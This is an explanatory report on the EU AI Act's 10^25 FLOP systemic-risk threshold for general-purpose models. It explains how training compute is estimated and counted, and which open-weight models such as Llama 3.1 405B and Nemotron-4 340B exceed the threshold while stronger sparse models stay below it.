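# Open-weight AI models above 10^25 FLOP and the EU's systemic-risk threshold, 2024 to 2025

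## How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified by default as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two large language models released in mid-2024 for anyone to download, each exceeded this threshold.

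The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The 10^25 FLOP threshold determines only a model's default classification. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

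### Operations, weights and licences

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of digits scaled by an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as a multiplication. A language model is a large set of numeric values, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes text. This takes an enormous number of operations, and the total is called training compute.

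FLOP, a count of operations, is sometimes confused with FLOPS, the operations per second that chipmakers use to measure speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need about a year. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

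Engineers call most of a model's parameters its weights. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them, which lets people run the model on their own machines and retrain it for new purposes. The developer then has no practical way to recall it. Whether the model is also open source under the AI Act depends on its licence. The European Commission reserves the Act's open-source exemptions for licences that let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation, and the developer must also publish the architecture and usage information along with the weights. A licence that excludes certain companies or uses does not qualify, even if the weights are public. Many programmers would use a stricter definition of open source. They see weights as more like a compiled program than source code, because the data and code that produced them can stay private.

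Whether a model is open-source matters less for the largest models, because open-source developers lose their exemption from some of the Act's paperwork once their model has systemic risk.

### The two classes

Models with systemic risk are a subset of general-purpose AI models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can serve as a component in many different systems. No developer can measure significant generality, so the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under this rule, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically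 takes about that much compute.

The rule is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the class even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is included even if it was trained with less than 10^23. The Guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

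The threshold for the stricter class is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but this presumption can be rebutted.

*Article 3* of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security,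 fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts in its Guidelines that the capability level will change as models improve. A model's training compute does not change, so a model that was near the frontier in mid-2024 can stay above the threshold permanently, even after newer models far surpass it. This is the main reason the presumption needs to be rebuttable.

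In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) question the definition itself, asking why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk mostly concerns how failures spread between institutions, and a modest model used in many critical services could cause failures that spread in the same way. The objection to the word "systemic" seems right. It is a weaker argument against having a special class for frontier models, since a regulator may want to look hardest at new and poorly understood capabilities whatever the class is called.

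Article 51 also provides for evaluating capabilities directly, with benchmarks and other technical tools. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce results from a varied set of existing benchmarks to a small number of capability scores. Models at the top of that scale would count as having high-impact capabilities. Under the Guidelines, however, compute remains the only measure that triggers the presumption for a newly trained model until the Commission adopts further rules.

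### Why legislators counted operations

The number of operations used in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so doubling either one doubles the count. A regulator can therefore set a single compute threshold instead of separate ones for model size and data. Developers also know the figure before a large run begins, because they have to reserve chips and money for it, whereas benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test.

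The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold.

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this choice. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting data. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risks, because people can misuse the model for more purposes and more people come to rely on it. A developer could tune a model to score badly on a particular benchmark without losing much, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, because a cloud company knows how much computing it has sold to a customer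 without seeing the customer's data or designs.

A compute threshold also tends to keep small developers out of scope, because training with more compute costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The Commission, citing Epoch AI, gives a figure of tens of millions of euros. At either cost, few start-ups or university groups would exceed the threshold by accident.

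The main weakness of using compute is that it measures risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is tight. Some abilities appear suddenly. Risk also depends heavily on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Hacker and colleagues add that progress in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, had put the method in doubt before the rules were fully in place.

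Heim and Koessler recommend using the compute threshold only as a first filter, an inexpensive test that clears the great majority of models and picks out a few for a closer look. Model evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. EU law already has a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler find the AI Act mostly consistent with their advice. That looks fair, except that a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on all the extra duties at once, including security measures, before anyone has checked whether the model is dangerous.

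### From estimate to decision

The Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total compute before starting the main pre-training run, the long first stage that builds the model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when it becomes known that it will. Requiring notice this early is an exception, because the Act mostly does not regulate research and development before a model reaches the market.

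It is less clear how certain a developer must be before it has to notify. The Guidelines refer to cases where a developer can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose tying notification to the point at which a developer commits resources to pre-training, which has the advantage of leaving written records, and call for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty.

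A developer that estimates its model will use less than 10^25 FLOP must keep counting compute during training and afterwards, because the Commission treats any later work the developer does on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Further training could therefore push the model over the threshold after its release.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The developer may attach two kinds of argument that its model should, exceptionally, stay out of the stricter class.

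- The developer can dispute the presumption itself, by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects benchmark results here, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data.
- It can accept that the model is among the most advanced and argue that it presents no systemic risk anyway.

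The developer bears the burden of proof in both cases, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model slightly over 10^25 FLOP seems to have a decent chance of rebutting the presumption in a year when the leading models use many times more compute.

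A developer cannot use safeguards to support the second argument, whether they are already built or only planned. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, which someone has to keep assessing and containing. Without this rule, a developer could promise the measures that the law requires for models with systemic risk and so escape the requirement. The safeguards still count towards the developer's duty to mitigate risk.

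Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties either. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue if the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, so a developer has no incentive to file a weak case to buy time. Before a rejection, the developer can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult its file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it.

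If a developer fails to notify the Commission that its model meets the condition for systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of the model. The developer's duties then run from the date the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify.

### Models below the line, and moving the line

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act's enforcement. The criteria in Annex XIII to the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, the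 model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

This power partly answers the complaint that compute misses small models with wide influence, because the Commission can take a model's popularity into account. It can also cover models that are strong because of better methods rather than more training compute. Under this route, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. After six months, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

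More detailed rules on designation appear to be some way off. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had made work on the criteria a low priority for the year. The Commission can still designate models under the current annex, but developers of strong models below the threshold have little guidance on when it might do so.

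Finally, Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Such an act could raise or lower the figure, or add benchmarks alongside it. The article is worded as an obligation. The Commission "shall" adopt these acts when they are needed for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the article sets no date or test for deciding when that is.

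The EU's legislators did not change the figure when they amended the Act in 2026. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Article 51, which contains the threshold, unchanged. By April, the Commission had not committed to an update either, despite calls from experts and governments that Bertuzzi (2026) describes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. It is also debatable whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, because the same amount of compute can then produce a more capable model, and cheaper chips as a reason to raise it, because smaller and smaller developers would otherwise reach it.

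## How training compute is estimated

Developers and outside researchers estimate the total number of operations in a training run either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a developer discloses neither set of figures, researchers can make a much rougher estimate from the model's test scores.

### Counting from parameters and data

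Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an ordinary language model, training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each layer has to calculate how the error depends on its own weights and how it depends on the layer's input, because the previous layer's calculation uses that second result. Each calculation takes about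 as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four and the total is six. Updating the weights adds few enough operations to ignore, since it happens only once per large batch of tokens.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

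Meta states the same total. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives 9 trillion tokens, of which 8 trillion belong to the main run and 1 trillion to a final phase with a different mix of data:

6 × (340 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's public table *Compute-intensive models* uses the same calculation for both models.

The formula slightly overcounts compute in some ways and undercounts it in others. About 9.4 billion of Nemotron's parameters are embeddings, which convert tokens to numbers and back. Looking up a token takes no arithmetic, so a stricter count would exclude some of these parameters, but excluding all of them would lower the estimate by less than 3%.

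The formula's omission of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same text, matters more. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula. At that rate, the whole run comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Attention takes more compute on longer texts, and Meta also used about 800 billion tokens to train the model on progressively longer ones, up to 128,000 tokens each. Meta's description suggests that these tokens came on top of the 15.6 trillion, which would add at least another 5%. The true figure for Llama is therefore probably a little over 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

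For a sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model, P should be the number of active parameters, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and leaves most parameters unused. DBRX, a model from the data and AI company Databricks, has 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active on any input, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. *Compute-intensive models* therefore estimates its training compute as 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Using all 132 billion parameters would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

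### Counting from chips and time

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

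Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published enough to use both methods. The model card Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all sizes of the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B version. One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so this equals about 78 days on 16,384 chips. The chips were NVIDIA H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion in practice, or 38–43% utilisation, depending on the stage of training. With 400 trillion, its figure for 16,384 chips on texts of ordinary length, the calculation is:

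(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (400 × 10^12) ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate is about 17% higher than the other estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Lost time probably explains much of the gap. The chips train in lockstep, so one failure can force the whole job to restart, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. Useful training took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include downtime but the speeds don't, the hardware estimate falls to around 4.0 × 10^25. Counting attention operations raises the other estimate to 4.1 × 10^25, which brings the two within a few percent of each other. The GPU-hours may also include some fine-tuning, since the model card describes them as the total needed to train each model.

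NVIDIA's figures for each stage give Nemotron's training time. For most of the run, 6,144 H100s took 8.0 seconds per step, and each step covered 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, 7.6 trillion tokens take about 805,000 steps, or 75 days. At 41% utilisation, that comes to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding two short start-up stages and scaling up for the final trillion tokens gives about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 1.8 × 10^25 from the formula.

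This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the operations the model needs by the operations the chips could have performed in the same time, so multiplying the chips' possible operations by utilisation largely recovers NVIDIA's own count. The Llama check is somewhat better because the GPU-hours are a separate record of how long the chips ran.

Most developers publish less than Meta did for Llama. Without Meta's utilisation figure, Epoch AI's typical utilisation range would give an estimate for Llama of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI therefore prefers to calculate compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens when it has them.

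### Guessing from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither its data nor its hardware, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

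Newer models score higher with the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate how much they used. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do much of their computation when answering a question and their scores may therefore relate to training compute differently.

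To test the method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data, one at a time, and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch estimated Llama 3.1 405B at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10^25, correctly placing it above the EU threshold. It estimated Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 1.5 × 10^25 against a true 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the threshold. The largest error among the named models was for DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese open-weight model, estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 against a true 1.0 × 10^24.

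Estimates from benchmarks can be off by up to a factor of five, so an estimate would have to exceed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for one to be fairly confident that a model is above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is lower than that, though it is plausible given what is known of OpenAI's resources. The overestimates for Qwen and DeepSeek also suggest that the method is least reliable for unusually efficient models.

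Indirect estimates are needed less often for open-weight models, because anyone can read the parameter count from the published files and usually only the number of training tokens is in doubt. Mistral Large 2 is an exception. Mistral AI, a French company, published the model's weights with few training details, so Epoch had to combine benchmark scores with guesses about the company's computing cluster.

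### What the Commission counts

The calculations for Llama and Nemotron cover pre-training only, but the AI Act's count also includes later work on the model. In the annex to its Guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers:

- all training that directly changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant
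- generating synthetic data, meaning training material written by an AI model, if the data is not publicly accessible
- the training behind any existing weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

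Developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training the larger "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the teacher's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning
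- repeating calculations to save memory.

These additions are small for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt in part of its fine-tuning data and kept the best, so the rule on discarded samples applies. Meta reports more than 25 million synthetic examples, and the final responses in its fine-tuning data average about 310 tokens. Even if every example were the best of 30 answers from the 405B model, generating them would take roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or half a percent of the pre-training total. Meta also averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The compute for those versions counts too, but it is small because the fine-tuning data is much smaller than the pre-training data.

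NVIDIA relied even more heavily on synthetic data, which made up over 98% of the examples it used to fine-tune Nemotron. Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model from Mistral AI, generated many of the prompts. The Commission's rule applies regardless of who owns the model that generates the data, so the compute used to run Mixtral would count unless the data is public.

The exemption for distillation could make a much bigger difference. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models, including a 70B version pre-trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had to add the 405B model's training compute, the 70B model's total would be far above the threshold. Under the Guidelines, it seems to stay below, with only the compute for generating private data added. The exemption has a practical justification, since one teacher can help train many models and counting its compute for each would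 inflate their totals. But it also leaves out a real source of capability, and a developer could keep a very large model private while releasing strong distilled models that never reach 10^25 FLOP.

Leaving out public synthetic data creates a similar gap. The Commission excludes such data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could also lower its own compute count by publishing the data it generated, although that would give competitors something valuable.

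Epoch AI counts less compute than the Commission does. Its main figure includes pre-training and any pre-trained model that the developer built on, but Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column, and its standard formula has no term for generating synthetic data. Its figures are therefore best treated as lower estimates of the compute that counts under the law. The difference is minor for the two 2024 models, but it could change the classification of a model estimated to be just under the threshold if its developer used a lot of compute for later training.

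Both count every operation equally, whatever the number format. An 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, even though a chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. A developer that switches to 8-bit operations can therefore reach the threshold with fewer chip-hours.

### The 30% margin

A developer may use any estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends.

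Applied to the two models and to a hypothetical estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin gives these ranges:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Range with 30% margin | Clear of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7–4.9 × 10^25 | Yes, above |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.3–2.3 × 10^25 | Yes, above |
| Hypothetical model | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.8–1.4 × 10^25 | No |

The whole range lies above the threshold only if the estimate is at least 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, and below it only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Several models on Epoch's list have estimates of 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they could be on either side of the threshold even if the estimates meet the Commission's standard of accuracy.

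Epoch AI gives wider error bands. It labels its records for Llama and Nemotron "Confident", which it defines as accurate within a factor of three. By that definition, Nemotron's true figure could be as low as 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This seems much too cautious for a model whose developer published both the parameter and token counts. The label covers a broad category of records, and the known sources of error for Nemotron amount to a few percent.

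The error margin sets how accurate an estimate must be, and developers cannot subtract it from the result. A developer that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, should notify the Commission even though the true figure may be lower. If a developer's good-faith estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that estimate does not require it to notify, though its model may have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

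## Which open-weight models exceed the threshold, and which strong ones do not

Among open-weight models released up to February 2026, published training details put only NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B clearly above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2 probably exceed it too. The stronger open-weight models that Chinese developers released in 2025 and early 2026 stayed below it, mostly because their sparse designs need less computation per token.

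### The candidates on Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model above the threshold and found 33. The list is undated but probably reflects about June 2025, because it includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but not xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The number had risen quickly from around 20 at the end of 2024, according to a count of Epoch's database in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

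Epoch suspects another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. For some, the estimate's error range includes 10^25 FLOP, and for others the developer disclosed too little to support an estimate.

The search covered companies with enough chips for a very large training run, the top models on the main leaderboards (including Chinese ones), and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. It could have missed a large open-weight model only if that model had both few downloads and mediocre performance.

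Epoch counts Llama 3.1 405B and its fine-tuned versions as one model. The European Commission likewise treats a developer's later versions as the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

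Four of the 33 models have public weights. The table also includes two whose status is less clear, Llama 4 Behemoth and Pangu Ultra:

| Model | Release | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Public |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Public |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Public, for non-commercial use |
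| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision | Public since August 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | High-precision, but preliminary | No known release |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision | No known release |

Mistral Large 2 is probably above the threshold, though perhaps by less than Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP suggests. It is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, and Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train it. The model would cross the threshold at about 13.6 trillion tokens, which is quite plausible, since Meta used 15.6 trillion for a model it released the same week. But Epoch's estimate implies about 28 trillion tokens. The highest disclosed figure for a 2024 model in Tramel's table of flagship open-weight models, last updated on 13 February 2026, is 18 trillion, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

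Epoch estimated Grok-2's training compute from the training time, the chips xAI had available, and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. The model would fall below the threshold only if this estimate were three times too high. xAI first offered Grok-2 only through its own services and published the weights about a year later.

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it, alongside two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, whose weights it published immediately. It does not seem to have published Behemoth's weights. Tramel's table includes Scout and Maverick but not Behemoth, which at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been the largest open-weight model by training compute.

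Huawei's Pangu Ultra is so close to the threshold that, within the Commission's 30% margin, the true figure could be on either side. Huawei presented it as a model for commercial customers, and there is no sign of a public download. Tramel's table lists no Huawei models, so Pangu Ultra's absence from it is weak evidence.

### Why the list stayed short

After 2024, developers of the largest open-weight models mostly switched to sparse designs. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

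6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model of the same total size would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the same data, six times the threshold. The same calculation, with the parameter and token counts in Tramel's table, puts the other leading sparse models below the threshold as well:

| Model | Developer | Release | Active / total parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
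|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 37bn / 671bn | 14.8tn | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 22bn / 235bn | 36tn | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 32bn / 1tn | 15.5tn | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 32bn / 355bn | 23tn | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 32bn / 1tn | 30.5tn | 5.9 × 10^24 |
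| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 40bn / 744bn | 28.5tn | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The Kimi K2.5 figure includes the original Kimi K2 training run, because Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens it used to pre-train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. But the model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so pre-training would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. No developer in Tramel's table reports more than 40 trillion.

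Dense open-weight models also became much smaller. None of the 2025 dense models in Tramel's table has more than 32 billion parameters. They can still use a lot of compute if trained for long enough. Qwen3 32B also trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the sparse Qwen3-235B used with seven times as many parameters. Among models with disclosed figures, Qwen2.5 72B from 2024 is still the closest to the threshold without exceeding it, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

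A few models are harder to exclude because their developers have not disclosed how much data they used. Cohere's Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, all active, and would have crossed the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large has 94 billion active parameters and would have crossed it at about 18 trillion. Both companies are much smaller than Meta or Alibaba, so they are unlikely to have trained on that much data in 2024, but nothing they published rules it out.

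These calculations cover only pre-training, but the Commission also counts later training. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made from V3 with reinforcement learning, so the later training added almost a fifth. GLM-5, with a pre-training estimate of 6.8 × 10^24, would need about 46% more to cross the threshold. That would have been a large addition in early 2025, but developers have since put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, so the estimate leaves less room below the threshold than it seems to.

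Larger pre-training runs are also bringing open-weight models closer to the threshold. Kimi K2.5 used about twice as much compute as Kimi K2, and GLM-5 used about 55% more than GLM-4.5. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and a sparse model trained on as much data would cross the threshold with 58 billion. Tramel's table ends in mid-February 2026, so it doesn't show whether later models such as DeepSeek-V4 have crossed the threshold.

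### Less compute, higher scores

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, it ranked second of the 67 models that Epoch AI tracked, on an index that combines results from many benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Llama 3.1-405B*). It has since fallen to 169th of 248, tied with three others. Its score is 128, and the best model's is 173.

The model scores 85% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, where the best score is 88%. The gap is much wider on harder tests. The model correctly answers 51% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, while the best model answers 97%. It solves 8% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, and the best model solves 93%. The Cybench gap matters more here than the MMLU result because cyberattacks are one of the risks that the EU's rules for the most advanced models aim to contain.

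Many of the models that overtook it used far less training compute. Epoch AI's index gives these scores for open-weight models:

| Model version | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 128.5 |
| Grok-2 (December 2024) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 132.3 |
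| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.5 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 134.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 135.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.6 |

In this table, every model below the legal threshold scores higher than every model above it. Kimi K2 scores almost seven points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a thirteenth of the compute. Epoch describes a gap of around seven points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

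Better methods explain much of this. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, used the same 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP as Kimi K2 but scored nine points lower, at 125.5. Reasoning models have a further advantage because they do extra computation while answering, which isn't counted as training compute. This helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than an early version of xAI's Grok 3, for which Epoch estimates almost 90 times as much training compute.

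Developers can train models with popular tests in mind, so benchmark scores may somewhat overstate the newer models' abilities. This seems unlikely to explain a pattern that holds across five models from four companies.

Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by three months on average, or about seven points. The estimate probably dates from late 2025, since it uses GPT-5 as a reference. If it is roughly right, open-weight models can come within months of the frontier without their developers having to notify the Commission.

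### Too low, or too blunt

More models pass a fixed threshold each year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected how many models will exceed various compute levels and concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is still above the threshold although well over a hundred models now score higher, and regulators who spend time on it have less time for frontier models.

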